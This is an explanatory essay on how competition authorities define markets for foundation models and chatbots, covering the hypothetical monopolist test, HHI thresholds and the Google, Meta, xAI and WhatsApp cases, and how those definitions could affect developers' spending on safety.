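# Market Definition in AI Antitrust Cases and Its Effect on Safety Investment

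## How antitrust law defines a market, and how the result can reach a safety budget

Market definition is the step in an antitrust case where an authority or court decides which products compete with one another, and in what area. Antitrust law, called competition law in Europe, prohibits firms from fixing prices with one another, abusing a dominant position, or merging where the merger would weaken competition. Most of its rules apply only where a firm has, or would gain, market power, which is the ability to keep price above, or quality below, the competitive level for a lasting period. A firm's size doesn't establish whether it has this power. The only ferry company on a river has little power over its passengers if there is a bridge nearby. The investigator therefore first identifies the relevant market, meaning the products that constrain the firm and the area in which they do so, and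 then judges the firm's strength within it.

Authorities in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom now have to define markets for AI products, including foundation models (large models, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many uses), the chatbots built on them, and the chips and cloud computing they run on. The few companies that build frontier models, those at or near the highest capability available, also decide how much to spend on making them safe. One common fear is a race to the bottom, in which rivals each release earlier or spend less on safety than they would if they decided jointly. If that fear is right, a court that finds too little competition and orders more of it could make AI less safe, but the same order could make AI safer if firms are more careless when they have no rivals.

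### The statutes

The two main US antitrust statutes are the Sherman Act of 1890 and the Clayton Act of 1914. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between firms that unreasonably restrain trade, and Section 2 prohibits a firm from gaining or keeping a monopoly by improper means, or trying to. Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits mergers and stock purchases that may substantially lessen competition. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) share enforcement.

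The EU's main antitrust rules are in the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 101 prohibits agreements that restrict competition but exempts some that benefit consumers. Article 102 prohibits abuse of a dominant position. A separate Merger Regulation covers mergers.

Under section 2 of the Sherman Act, a plaintiff must prove monopoly power, which courts nearly always measure within a defined market. Section 7 of the Clayton Act concerns competition "in any line of commerce", which courts read as a relevant market. Under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the need for a market depends on which rule applies. Under the per se rule, judges condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, without examining the market. Under the rule of reason, they weigh a restraint's harm to competition against its benefits and usually require proof of market power. European practice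 is similar. According to the *Commission Notice on the definition of the relevant market* (2024), the European Commission generally defines a market to establish dominance under Article 102 and regularly does so in merger cases. Under Article 101, it tends to define one when an agreement's effect is in question, but usually not when the agreement's object is to restrict competition, as in a cartel. It may also leave the boundary open if every plausible boundary would lead to the same result.

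Two newer regimes do not require regulators to define a relevant market. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022, the Commission designates large platforms as "gatekeepers", chiefly by size. The thresholds are €7.5 billion of yearly turnover in the EU or a market value of €75 billion, together with 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The platform must also provide a service on a fixed list, which as adopted includes search engines, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing but has no entry for foundation models. In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act of 2024 allows the Competition and Markets Authority to give a firm "strategic market status" in a digital activity where the firm has substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance. The authority must analyse competition before doing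 so, but it need not formally define a market.

### The hypothetical monopolist test

Where a case does need a market, the standard method is a thought experiment.

1. Start with a narrow group of products that includes the one under investigation, say paid subscriptions to two similar chatbots. This is the candidate market.
2. Imagine that a single company sold everything in the group.
3. Suppose that this company raised the price by a small but lasting amount. US agencies usually take 5%, the Commission 5 to 10%.
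4. Estimate how many sales it would lose to products outside the group. If the rise would still pay, the group is a relevant market. If too many customers would leave, add the closest substitute and start again.

"Too many" has an exact meaning. Let *t* be the price rise and *m* the margin, meaning the share of the price left over after the cost of serving one more customer. Before the rise, the company earns *m* on each unit of price. Afterwards it earns *m* + *t*, but on a fraction 1 − *L* of its former sales, where *L* is the loss. It breaks even when (*m* + *t*)(1 − *L*) = *m*, which gives

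*L* = *t* / (*t* + *m*).

The critical loss is the share of sales a seller can lose before a price rise becomes unprofitable. For a 5% rise and a 60% margin, it is 0.05/0.65, or 7.7% of sales. Suppose a million people pay $20 a month for a service that costs $8 per subscriber to run. The seller earns $12 million a month. At $21, it earns $13 per subscriber and needs only about 923,000 subscribers to make the same $12 million, so it can lose about 77,000 without earning less. The calculation excludes the cost of training the model because the company has already paid it and it doesn't change with the number of subscribers.

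High margins often point to narrow markets when firms set prices to maximise profit, even though they lower the critical loss. The critical loss is 7.7% at a 60% margin and would be 14.3% at 30%, so it takes fewer lost customers to defeat a price rise on a high-margin product such as software, which on its own suggests a wide market. But a firm that can keep a 60% margin at its profit-maximising price has customers who do not leave easily. By the usual pricing formula, a 5% rise by that firm alone would lose it about 5%/0.6, or 8.3%, of its sales. Some of those customers would switch to other products in the candidate market, and the hypothetical monopolist would keep them. It needs to keep only about one in thirteen of the customers who leave for its loss to fall below 7.7%. This reasoning fails for a developer that sets low prices today to gain users, because its margin is then a poor guide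 to how loyal they are.

The hypothetical monopolist test can mislead in cases about existing market power. A monopolist has already raised its price to the point where any further rise would drive off too many customers, so a test that starts from that price will always suggest that the market is wider than the monopolist's own product. Lawyers call this the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 US Supreme Court case in which other wrapping materials were treated as substitutes for cellophane. The European Commission may instead start from an estimate of the price under more effective competition, or turn to other evidence. In most cases it uses the test only as a framework for interpreting evidence such as past switching, internal documents and the cost of changing supplier, and no rule requires it to calculate anything.

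A market's boundary sometimes depends on how easily suppliers can switch between products. In a steel merger, the Commission put many grades of stainless steel in one market because mills could change grades quickly with the same equipment, even though customers could not swap one grade for another. A frontier developer might similarly argue that models for coding and models for legal work belong in one market. It would have to show that most, if not all, suppliers could switch in the short term with insignificant extra cost or risk. Many firms that sell a coding assistant built on another company's model probably could not.

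### Free products, and products that change every few months

The price test gives no answer for a chatbot that people use without paying, because a five per cent increase on a price of zero is still zero. The Commission holds that a market can still exist. If a provider gives a service away to one group of users to earn money from another, such as advertisers, the authority can treat the groups as one market or as several linked ones. For the free side, it can ask how users would respond to a small, lasting fall in quality.

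In the Google Android case, the European Commission considered whether phone makers, users and app developers would leave Android's app stores for those of other licensable operating systems if the Android stores became slightly worse. The EU's General Court accepted this as relevant evidence in 2022, and held that the Commission did not have to put a precise figure on the deterioration. This flexibility makes the test less rigorous. Because no agreed unit exists for measuring a 5% fall in a chatbot's quality, and the Commission does not usually work out whether the fall would be profitable, it has to make a qualitative judgement about who would switch.

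Safety can enter the analysis as part of quality. The European Commission takes into account whatever customers consider relevant, such as a product's security and privacy. Suppose one company owned every frontier chatbot and cut back its checks for wrong medical advice. If users noticed and moved to search engines or telephone helplines, those services would constrain the company and might belong in the same market.

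Now suppose the developer weakened the checks that stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen. Almost no customers would notice, so almost none would leave, and the developer would save money. Some customers would even prefer the weaker checks, because the model would refuse fewer requests. The same would be true if the chatbot were one of twenty. Applied to this kind of safety, the test would therefore make each chatbot a market of its own. That is absurd as a description of competition, but it does reflect the fact that the threat of losing customers does not deter the developer from weakening these checks, however many rivals it has. Economists call the resulting damage external harm, because it falls on people other than the developer and its customers, and the developer does not pay for it.

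Rapid model releases cause a different problem. Analysts commonly treat a price rise as lasting if it holds for about a year, and a developer may replace its leading model more than once in that time. A customer who changes supplier during the year may have left because of the price or because a competitor released a better model, and sales data will not separate the two. It is also unclear what a constant price means when $20 buys a much more capable product each year.

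The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group sceptical of antitrust enforcement in technology, argued in comments to the Justice Department that nobody yet knows where the boundaries of AI markets lie. It said that market shares are volatile because a breakthrough can overturn them, and that AI products often compete with things that are not AI, such as human translators or ordinary statistical software. It warned that authorities that define markets now risk defining them too narrowly and suppressing useful conduct. The point about volatility is sound, but the one about translators is weaker, because two products can do the same job without being in the same market. If machine translation costs a small fraction of what a person charges, very few customers will go back to human translators when its price rises by 5%. The market's boundary depends on how many customers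 are close to switching, which investigators can find out. *Competition concerns with foundation models* (Mitra, 2025) starts from similar difficulties but calls for more scrutiny of the industry, and suggests that foundation models may need new approaches to defining markets, possibly with a separate market for data.

The European Commission already has some ways to account for products that do not yet exist. It can place a product still in development in the market it is likely to join, as it has done with cancer drugs and gas turbines. When research is too early to have a definite product, the Commission can identify the area in which firms compete to innovate. In the merger of the chemical companies Dow and DuPont, it defined national markets for existing crop-protection products and separately analysed innovation in "innovation spaces" that were global or at least Europe-wide. An authority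 could treat frontier AI the same way, with one boundary for the sale of current models and another for competition to build the next ones. The second may matter more for safety, because firms decide how long to test a new model, and whether to hold it back, as part of that competition.

### How the boundary decides the finding

Once the authority has defined a market, it can calculate each firm's share and use the shares to measure concentration. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. The index is 10,000 if one firm has the whole market and 2,000 if five firms have equal shares. When firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, it rises by 2*ab*.

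US agencies use the index to decide which mergers to presume unlawful. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the merger guidelines it issued jointly with the FTC in 2023, the presumption arises if a merger raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market. The 2010 guidelines were more lenient, requiring an HHI above 2,500 and a rise of more than 200 points, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). After the change of administration, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told staff in February 2025 that the commission would keep using the 2023 guidelines until the agencies adopted a revision, and the Department of Justice circulated a matching memorandum.

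Four hypothetical frontier developers have 40, 30, 20 and 10% of frontier-model sales, and the smaller two want to merge. If the market is frontier models alone, the HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000, and the merger adds 2 × 20 × 10 = 400. But the judge might find that customers would readily switch to smaller developers and to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In this wider market, the same four firms hold 20, 15, 10 and 5%, and ten others hold 5% each. The HHI is then 1,000, and the merger adds 100. The table also includes an intermediate case with five outside firms at 5% each.

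| Market | Shares of the four, % | HHI before | Merger adds | HHI after | Presumed unlawful, 2023 guidelines | Presumed unlawful, 2010 guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models only | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 3,000 | 400 | 3,400 | Yes | Yes |
| With five other firms | 30, 22.5, 15, 7.5 | 1,812.5 | 225 | 2,037.5 | Yes | No |
| With ten other firms | 20, 15, 10, 5 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 | No | No |

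The companies, products and customers are the same in all three rows. Because the index squares the shares, halving every share cuts the merger's contribution to a quarter, so a modest shift in the market boundary greatly changes the result. The change of guidelines matters only in the middle row.

The merging firms can rebut the presumption, though they need stronger evidence the further the figures lie above the thresholds. The guidelines do not bind judges, and the Congressional Research Service thought it was unclear how far courts would follow the agencies in giving market structure so much weight.

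The boundary matters as much in cases about a single firm. European courts presume dominance from a share of 50% and have found it at around 40%. The largest developer could therefore be dominant in the frontier market, but almost certainly not in the wider one, where it would have 20%. American courts rarely find monopoly power when a firm has less than half the market. The FTC lost its monopoly case against Meta in 2025 after the judge put TikTok and YouTube in the same market as Facebook and Instagram.

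Market shares also depend on what the authority counts. The Commission normally uses sales, but it can use active users, website visits or downloads when these are more informative. For a chatbot with hundreds of millions of free users and a few million paying ones, the choice of measure could change its share as much as the market boundary does.

### What safety investment consists of

Safety investment means the money, compute and staff that a developer uses, and the delays it accepts, to reduce the harm its models may do. These investments share little besides their purpose, and they benefit different people.

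| Kind | What the developer pays for | Who gains | What customers can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Trials for errors and dangerous abilities, before and after release | Customers, where the tests catch errors; the public, where they catch means of attack | Published results, though seldom how hard the testers tried |
| Safeguards | Refusals, filters, monitoring for misuse | Mainly the public; also customers with children or sensitive data | A good deal, including every wrong refusal |
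| Research | Methods for understanding and controlling models | Everyone, including rivals who read the papers | The papers, but hardly whether the product uses them |
| Security | Protection of customers' data and of the model's parameters | Customers, for the data; the developer and the public, for the parameters | Certificates, and breaches after the fact |
| Delay | Revenue lost while a finished model waits | Customers and the public | The release date, but not the reason for it |

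A developer can expect customers to pay for safety only where they benefit from it and can see it. Protecting a business customer's own data comes closest to meeting both conditions, because large customers care about it and can demand audits and write penalties into contracts. Tests of whether a model could assist a terrorist meet neither condition well, because they mostly benefit strangers and a buyer cannot easily tell a thorough test from a perfunctory one.

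Most of the cost of delaying a release depends on what rivals do. An extra month of testing costs a sole developer a month's revenue from the new model, less whatever the old one still earns. If a rival can release in that month, the developer may also lose customers for good. The extra market share that a firm keeps because it released before its rivals is its first-mover advantage, and the larger it is, the more a delay costs. The cost of safety research, by contrast, is largely fixed, so a developer with many customers spends less per customer, but competitors who paid nothing get part of the benefit.

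### From a legal finding to a safety budget

A market definition by itself changes none of these costs and benefits. The day after a judge defines the market, a developer still has the same rivals, customers and exposure to lawsuits. The European Commission treats the definition as an intermediate step that does not prejudge the outcome of a case. Incentives change when an authority acts on the definition, or when firms adjust their plans because they expect it to. This can happen in three ways.

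An authority can change the number and size of the firms. In the example above, a judge who accepts the frontier-only market may well block the merger, leaving four developers that each choose their own release dates. A judge who accepts the wide market will probably allow it, leaving three. Courts can also break up a monopolist under section 2, though they seldom do. Much of the effect comes without any ruling. Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025), a law firm's review, recalls that the concern about those guidelines extended to deals they might deter. The effect of having one fewer developer on safety spending is not obvious. The merged firm would have less reason to hurry and more sales over which to spread research costs. But it would also have one fewer rival to lose customers to if its product proved unsafe in a way that customers noticed.

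A second possibility is that the authority leaves the firms as they are and imposes duties on them, typically to share data or give rivals access. The Digital Markets Act already obliges a gatekeeper's search engine to share certain query and click data with competing search engines on fair terms, and a US court has ordered Google to share some of its search data. A similar duty for AI models could weaken the case for safeguards. If a competitor can obtain a model's capability through compulsory access and offer it without restrictions, the developer that restricts its own model gains less and protects the public less. Each additional party with access also adds to what must be secured. However, letting customers take their data and settings elsewhere could strengthen the case for safeguards, because customers could more easily leave a supplier after a visible lapse.

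Authorities have reason to suspect that a dominant firm will cite safety to keep competitors out. The heads of the EU, UK and US competition authorities wrote in *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024) that AI products should be able to work with one another, and that claims that interoperability requires sacrificing privacy or security "will be closely scrutinized". A developer with a real security objection to an access order would therefore have to document it well, which is a reason to spend on measuring the risk.

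The finding can also determine whether competitors may work on safety together. Rivals might share test methods, warn one another of attacks, jointly fund research or agree to delay releases, and section 1 or Article 101 applies to all such agreements. When an agreement's legality depends on its effects, the parties' combined market share matters a great deal. A 2023 EU regulation exempts many research and development agreements between competitors whose combined share does not exceed 25%. The two smaller developers in the example together have 30% of the frontier market and 15% of the wide one. Their joint safety research programme could therefore qualify for the exemption under the wide definition but not under the narrow one, in which case they would have to assess its legality themselves. All four developers together would exceed the limit under either definition, with 100% of the frontier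 market or 50% of the wide one. An agreement to delay releases is harder to defend however the market is defined, because it limits what the parties sell.

The United States used to have a comparable threshold. Its 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors included a "safety zone" for many joint projects whose participants together held no more than 20% of each affected market. According to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026), the two agencies withdrew these guidelines in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into new ones on February 23, 2026. They were still working on the new guidelines in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *The Prompt* (2026), asked a panel of antitrust experts what to include. At that point, American developers that wanted to pool safety research had no official market-share threshold to plan by.

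## How courts and authorities have drawn the market for AI models and chatbots

Courts have so far said more about how chatbots relate to older products than about the boundaries of a market for AI itself. Federal judges in Washington decided two large cases, one on search engines and one on social networks, in which the industry changed during the litigation. Market definition was central to both, and the government won the first and lost the second. A lawsuit in Texas and several proceedings over WhatsApp have since raised the question of chatbots directly.

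### Search engines and chatbots

The Department of Justice and a group of states sued Google in 2020 for monopolising search. They proposed a market for "general search services", meaning engines such as Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo that respond to any kind of query with results from across the web. Google proposed a much wider market that included other sites where people look things up, such as Amazon for products and Expedia for flights. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta accepted the government's version, in which Google handled about 90% of queries. He ruled that Google had unlawfully protected its monopoly through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers.

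Mehta relied mainly on a list of practical signs that the Supreme Court set out in 1962, including whether an industry treats a product as a separate business and whether the product has distinctive uses. He did not calculate a critical loss. A traveller can use Expedia instead of Google, but not for help with a tax form. On this reasoning, a product that does many jobs can be a market of its own even though each job has a specialist rival. A plaintiff could make a similar argument about a general-purpose chatbot.

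Mehta also treated Google's freedom to make its product worse as a sign of monopoly power, just as the freedom to raise prices would be. In 2020 Google had studied the effect of making its search results significantly worse and concluded that its search revenue would not suffer. No court has come much closer to applying the hypothetical monopolist test to a free product. But the study covered the usefulness of results, which users can judge for themselves, and not precautions that they never see.

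Chatbots played only a small part in the 2024 ruling. The witnesses testified in late 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release. Based on their testimony, Mehta found that generative AI could not yet replace the crawling, indexing and ranking of web pages, and that search engines still needed data about their users' behaviour.

Mehta did think that chatbots had made search more competitive. In February 2023 Google rushed to announce its chatbot, Bard, one day before Microsoft added ChatGPT's technology to Bing, and Mehta cited this as perhaps the clearest example of competition improving search. It could also be an example of a race. Bard's first advertisement contained a factual error about a space telescope, and when the press noticed, Google's parent company lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. Competition had hastened the launch. It probably also helped make the mistake expensive,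 because investors could see a rival ready to take Google's customers, but that effect depended on the error being one that anyone could check.

By the remedies hearing in spring 2025, chatbots had become a central subject. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in April, and blamed AI. Google replied publicly that total queries from Apple devices were still growing. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified that OpenAI had asked to use Google's search results to improve its answers and that Google had refused. In his ruling of September 2, 2025, Mehta wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case. He found that tens of millions of people were using chatbots to find information they would once have searched for, although chatbots had not yet replaced search engines.

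This affected the remedy in two ways. Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop paying for default placement, partly because AI companies now had the money and technology to challenge Google. He also extended the restrictions to AI. Google may not sign exclusive distribution contracts for its Gemini chatbot app, and it must share some search data with competitors, which can include AI companies. Google came under a court order about chatbots although no judge had found that a chatbot market existed. A court may restrict what a monopolist does in a neighbouring business to stop it from repeating the same conduct there.

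Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department and most of the states cross-appealed the next month. If the appeal court upholds the market as defined in 2024 but thinks that market no longer exists, it is more likely to overturn the remedy than the finding of liability, because the finding concerns what Google did with the power it had at the time.

### A market that changed during the lawsuit

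The FTC had also sued in 2020, arguing that Facebook's owner, now called Meta, had bought Instagram and WhatsApp to preserve a monopoly. The agency defined the market as "personal social networking", meaning services for keeping up with friends and family. This definition excluded TikTok and YouTube, leaving Snapchat and a very small network called MeWe as the main rivals.

In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg rejected the FTC's proposed market. He found that looking at posts from friends took up only 17% of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7% of the time they spent on Instagram. They spent most of the rest watching algorithm-picked videos from strangers, as people also do on TikTok. He also had evidence that many users turned to TikTok and YouTube during a 2021 outage of Meta's apps, as did participants in an experiment whom Meta's expert paid to stay off the apps. Adding TikTok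 alone to the market was enough to defeat the FTC's case.

Evidence from outages has a weakness that would also apply to chatbots. When an app goes down, everyone who wants it must use something else or do without. Their choices identify the next-best product but give little indication of how many people would leave if the app stayed up and became 5% worse, which is what the hypothetical monopolist test measures. ChatGPT has also had long outages. An economist could measure whether its users went to Google, another chatbot or nothing at all, but would need further evidence before drawing a market boundary.

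The date for which the court assessed the market mattered as much as the method it used. The FTC sued under a statute aimed at firms that are breaking the law or are about to, so Boasberg required it to prove that Meta has monopoly power now, not that it had it in 2012 or 2020. When companies copy one another's features every year, a claim that was correct when the government filed it can therefore be wrong five years later. This would probably happen faster in an AI case. It should be less of a problem for a private plaintiff seeking damages, which compensate for past harm in the market as it was at the time.

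The FTC appealed in January 2026. Boasberg's ruling does not bind judges elsewhere, but an AI developer can cite it to argue that its rivals' products are converging. A plaintiff can counter with the Google ruling, arguing that an all-purpose product is distinct from specialized ones. A court could accept both arguments, because the first is about general-purpose products becoming more alike and the second compares them with specialized ones.

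### Chatbots on the iPhone

Elon Musk's companies X Corp. and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in Fort Worth, Texas, in August 2025. xAI, now SpaceXAI, makes the chatbot Grok. Apple had announced in June 2024 that it would build ChatGPT into the iPhone's operating system. According to the complaint, this made ChatGPT "the only generative AI chatbot integrated into the iPhone". The plaintiffs alleged that Apple had a monopoly in smartphones and OpenAI had one in generative AI chatbots, and they put ChatGPT's share of the chatbot market at 80% or more. They argued that the deal steered iPhone users' questions to ChatGPT and deprived competitors of the scale they needed to improve.

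Apple's lawyers responded that it was "widely known" that Apple intended to work with other chatbots too, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Denies Harming Musk's xAI by Teaming Up With OpenAI* (2025). Apple and OpenAI also denied that the arrangement had ever been exclusive.

In November 2025 Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss the case. MLex's *Apple, OpenAI fail to get X Corp.'s US antitrust case dismissed* (2025) reports that he thought the issues better suited to summary judgment, the later stage at which a judge looks at evidence. CTV News' *Apple and OpenAI must face X Corp's lawsuit for now* reports that he also cautioned against reading his brief order as a judgment on the merits. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the refusal lends little support to the idea that generative AI chatbots are a relevant market. Boasberg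 had also let the FTC's case go ahead, then rejected its market after hearing the evidence.

xAI then sought OpenAI's source code to show that Apple could have integrated Grok as well. Magistrate Judge Hal Ray refused the request in the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2026), dated January 22. He held that the code was not relevant to whether Apple had unlawfully excluded Grok, and that even if it were, xAI had not first tried to get the information by less intrusive means. Producing the code would have given a direct competitor what he called highly sensitive information. xAI also asked to search the files of Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI until he resigned in 2024 and publicly criticized the company's safety culture. The order does not record why xAI wanted the files, and Ray asked for further argument.

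On September 14, 2026, X and SpaceXAI dropped their claims against Apple but kept those against OpenAI, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI Resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms* reported that the court later refused to let OpenAI see the confidential settlement because it was not relevant to the remaining case.

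Apple's departure makes the chatbot market more important because the remaining claims are for monopolisation, which require the plaintiffs to show that OpenAI has monopoly power, or a dangerous probability of gaining it, in that market. Suppose ChatGPT has 80% of dedicated chatbot use. If the court also counts the AI answers in search engines, and people use those as much as all dedicated chatbots combined, ChatGPT's share falls to 40%, below what American courts normally require for a monopoly. OpenAI could also argue that Apple's freedom to add other chatbots shows that distribution is open.

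### Chatbots inside WhatsApp

European authorities have moved faster by alleging dominance in a market they already understood. In July 2025, the Italian Competition Authority opened a case against Meta for installing its assistant, Meta AI, in WhatsApp. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* describes the relevant market as "consumer communications apps", where the authority alleges that WhatsApp is dominant.

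In October 2025 Meta went further and changed the terms on which businesses use WhatsApp to exclude other companies' general-purpose assistants. A shop could still use a chatbot to handle its customers' questions, but OpenAI could no longer offer ChatGPT on WhatsApp. The Italian authority widened its case and in December ordered Meta to suspend the exclusion while the investigation continued. The European Commission opened its own proceedings on December 4. In February 2026 it sent Meta formal objections covering the European Economic Area except Italy, where an order was already in force, according to the Commission's *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures* (2026).

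The Brazilian authority, CADE, issued its first order in January 2026, after complaints from Luzia and Zapia, two companies whose assistants ran on WhatsApp. Meta contested the order, and CADE's tribunal upheld it in March. There too, the concern was WhatsApp's position in messaging. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law* ranks the Commission only third for speed.

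Meta then offered to readmit rivals for a fee. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Charging for each message is a particular problem for chatbots. At a hypothetical five cents a reply, a user who receives ten replies a day would cost the provider about €15 a month, for a service that most people use free.

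On June 9, 2026, the Commission ordered Meta to restore the earlier terms until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, whichever comes first. Such an order requires an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. The Commission has used this power only once before under its current procedural rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom. Meta said it would appeal and called the order a subsidy to OpenAI and other very large companies at the expense of the European businesses that pay for WhatsApp. Meta faces fines of up to 10% of its yearly revenue if it doesn't comply.

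The Commission published the full decision in October. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* summarises three defences that the Commission rejected: that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the exclusion, and that the fees had restored meaningful access.

In these cases, the authorities assess Meta's dominance in one market, messaging, and look for harm in another, AI assistants. They do not have to show that anyone dominates AI assistants, so they can define that market's outer boundary less precisely than xAI can in Texas. The boundary still matters when they assess harm. If assistants reach nearly everyone through their own apps and websites, losing WhatsApp does them little harm, which was essentially Meta's first defence. The harm probably differs between companies. When OpenAI left WhatsApp, it said more than 50 million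 people had used ChatGPT there, a small part of its total audience, whereas Luzia and Zapia had built their businesses around messaging.

Meta's own terms are some evidence of where the market boundary lies. Meta needed a rule to separate the assistants it regarded as rivals from the chatbots it was happy to host, and it chose the term "general-purpose". Because Meta has every reason to know its competitors, an authority may reasonably take this choice as a sign that the industry sees general-purpose assistants as a distinct business.

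The Digital Markets Act would have allowed the Commission to avoid most of these questions, since it covers virtual assistants and requires no market definition. But the Commission has never designated a virtual assistant under the law. European broadcasters asked it in March 2026 to designate assistants including Apple's Siri, and in April it concluded from its first review of the law that no amendment for AI was necessary (Constantin, 2026, *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*).

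### How broad is the market?

The International Center for Law & Economics has argued at greatest length for a broad market definition. In *ICLE Comments on Generative AI and Competition*, Manne, Auer and colleagues (2024) told the Japanese competition authority that there is no single AI market. They described AI as consisting of chips, data, algorithms and many kinds of application. Customers can use these through the cloud or on their own machines, and some can build them instead of buying. Many products combine AI with ordinary software and human supervision. The centre also counted products outside AI as rivals and warned against narrow definitions, as it did in its comments to the Justice Department.

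The two parts of this argument support different conclusions about market power. If AI products compete with translators, analysts and ordinary software, markets are wide and shares are small. But if AI is many distinct products for distinct needs, each market is narrow, and one firm could easily dominate some of them. Many separate markets would imply little market power only if firms could switch quickly between products, which firms that rent their models probably cannot do.

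Manne and colleagues also point out that the technology giants, despite their data, had failed to overtake ChatGPT, which was by far the most successful chatbot when they wrote in November 2024. This is a good answer to the fear that the companies with the most data would win. It is less convincing as evidence of weak market power, since ChatGPT's lead is what xAI complains about.

The opposing view is that people treat a general-purpose assistant as a distinct product, that the best models are a distinct product for demanding customers, and that whoever controls phones and messaging apps can decide which assistants grow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) lists three reasons why early success then leads to more success: conversations with users yield data for improving the model, a lab with a better internal model can use it to build the next one sooner, and an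 assistant that has learned someone's habits is hard to replace. These reasons explain why a firm's position might last once an authority has defined the market, but they don't establish where the market's boundary lies.

Three products show where the two views part.

Suppose a single company sold all the frontier models and raised its prices by 5%. At a 60% margin, the increase would be profitable if the company lost less than 7.7% of its sales. Suppose also that 30% of its sales are for routine work, such as sorting emails, that an open-weight model some months behind the frontier does equally well. If a quarter of that business left, the company would lose 7.5% of its sales and the increase would still be profitable, so frontier models would be a market of their own. If a third left, it would lose 10%, and the market would have to include the open-weight model. An investigator would need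 to know the customers very well to tell these two cases apart.

Some considerations favour the narrower market. Open-weight models are usually much cheaper, so customers who find them good enough have had a strong reason to switch already, and those who still pay for frontier models are more likely to need them. A seller that can charge more for difficult work than for routine work could also exploit the demanding customers separately, and the US merger guidelines allow a market to consist of such targeted customers. The argument for a broader market is that if open-weight models reach today's frontier in less than a year, no one can overcharge for today's level of capability for long. That protects a company that needs a certain level of skill at reading contracts, because it will soon have alternatives, but not a company that needs something better than its competitors have. Manne and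 colleagues quote the economist Susan Athey, who thought that two or three open models might provide enough competition if their quality was high enough. That condition looks easy to meet for routine work, but at the frontier a lag of even a few months leaves it unmet for the customers who most affect the price.

**A search engine with AI answers.** The case for including this kind of search engine in the chatbot market is much stronger. Many questions people ask chatbots are requests for facts, and a search engine that writes an answer at the top of the page meets the same need for free, on a site people already use. Mehta's 2025 findings describe this movement between the products. But substitution may be stronger in one direction. A chatbot monopolist might lose many users to search if its answers got worse, while a search monopolist might lose few to chatbots if its results did, because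 people still use search to reach particular websites. Search engines could then belong in the chatbot market without chatbots belonging in the search market. A person who uses ChatGPT to draft a contract or talk through a divorce also won't get that from a summary above a list of links. A search engine could offer it by adding a full conversational mode, but it would then contain a chatbot. A court that follows Boasberg would ask how people spend their time on each product and count the parts that overlap.

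Counting Google's AI answers as chatbots would also change the argument about distribution. Google needs nobody's permission to reach people who search, and it controls Android. OpenAI would face a large rival with better distribution than its own, which would help OpenAI in the Texas case but make Google's control of defaults more worrying.

A **coding agent** is software that reads a company's code, makes changes and tests them, with a person checking the result. A programmer who uses one cannot replace it with a search engine or an ordinary chat window without losing most of its value. Human programmers do the same work but, like human translators, usually cost too much for a 5% rise in the agent's price to send customers back to them. A separate market for coding agents therefore seems likely, which fits the "many distinct markets" half of the case for breadth but contradicts the half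 about human substitutes. However, developers often sell the coding agent and the chatbot in one subscription, so an authority may not be able to observe a separate price. Some agents also run on models from several developers, so customers can easily change the model while keeping the tool. Competition between models may therefore be intense even where customers are attached to their agent.

Control of phones and messaging apps hardly matters for this product, since programmers and their employers choose their tools deliberately. A dominant developer would have to restrict competitors another way, for instance by charging companies that make independent agents more for its model than it charges its own agent business.

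On present evidence, a market for general-purpose assistants is defensible, though AI answers in search are the hardest product to place inside or outside it. The claim that default settings shut rivals out of this market has some force for consumers but little for businesses. A single market for frontier models is harder to establish, because it would have to rest on the minority of tasks where a few months' lead determines which model customers buy. Developers' sales records contain evidence on those tasks, but no court in these cases has yet ruled on it.

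### Where safety came in

None of these decisions appears to have treated an AI model's safety, meaning the harm it might do to outsiders, as something on which products compete. The closest was accuracy, which is partly a safety matter, though of a kind that customers can see. The remedies hearing in the Google case dealt with "grounding", which means checking a chatbot's answer against search results so that it invents fewer facts. OpenAI wanted access to Google's search results for this purpose. Mehta also considered security in that case, but to decide who could be trusted with Google's data rather than which products customers prefer. A competitor that wants the data must meet data-security standards and must not pose a risk to national security.

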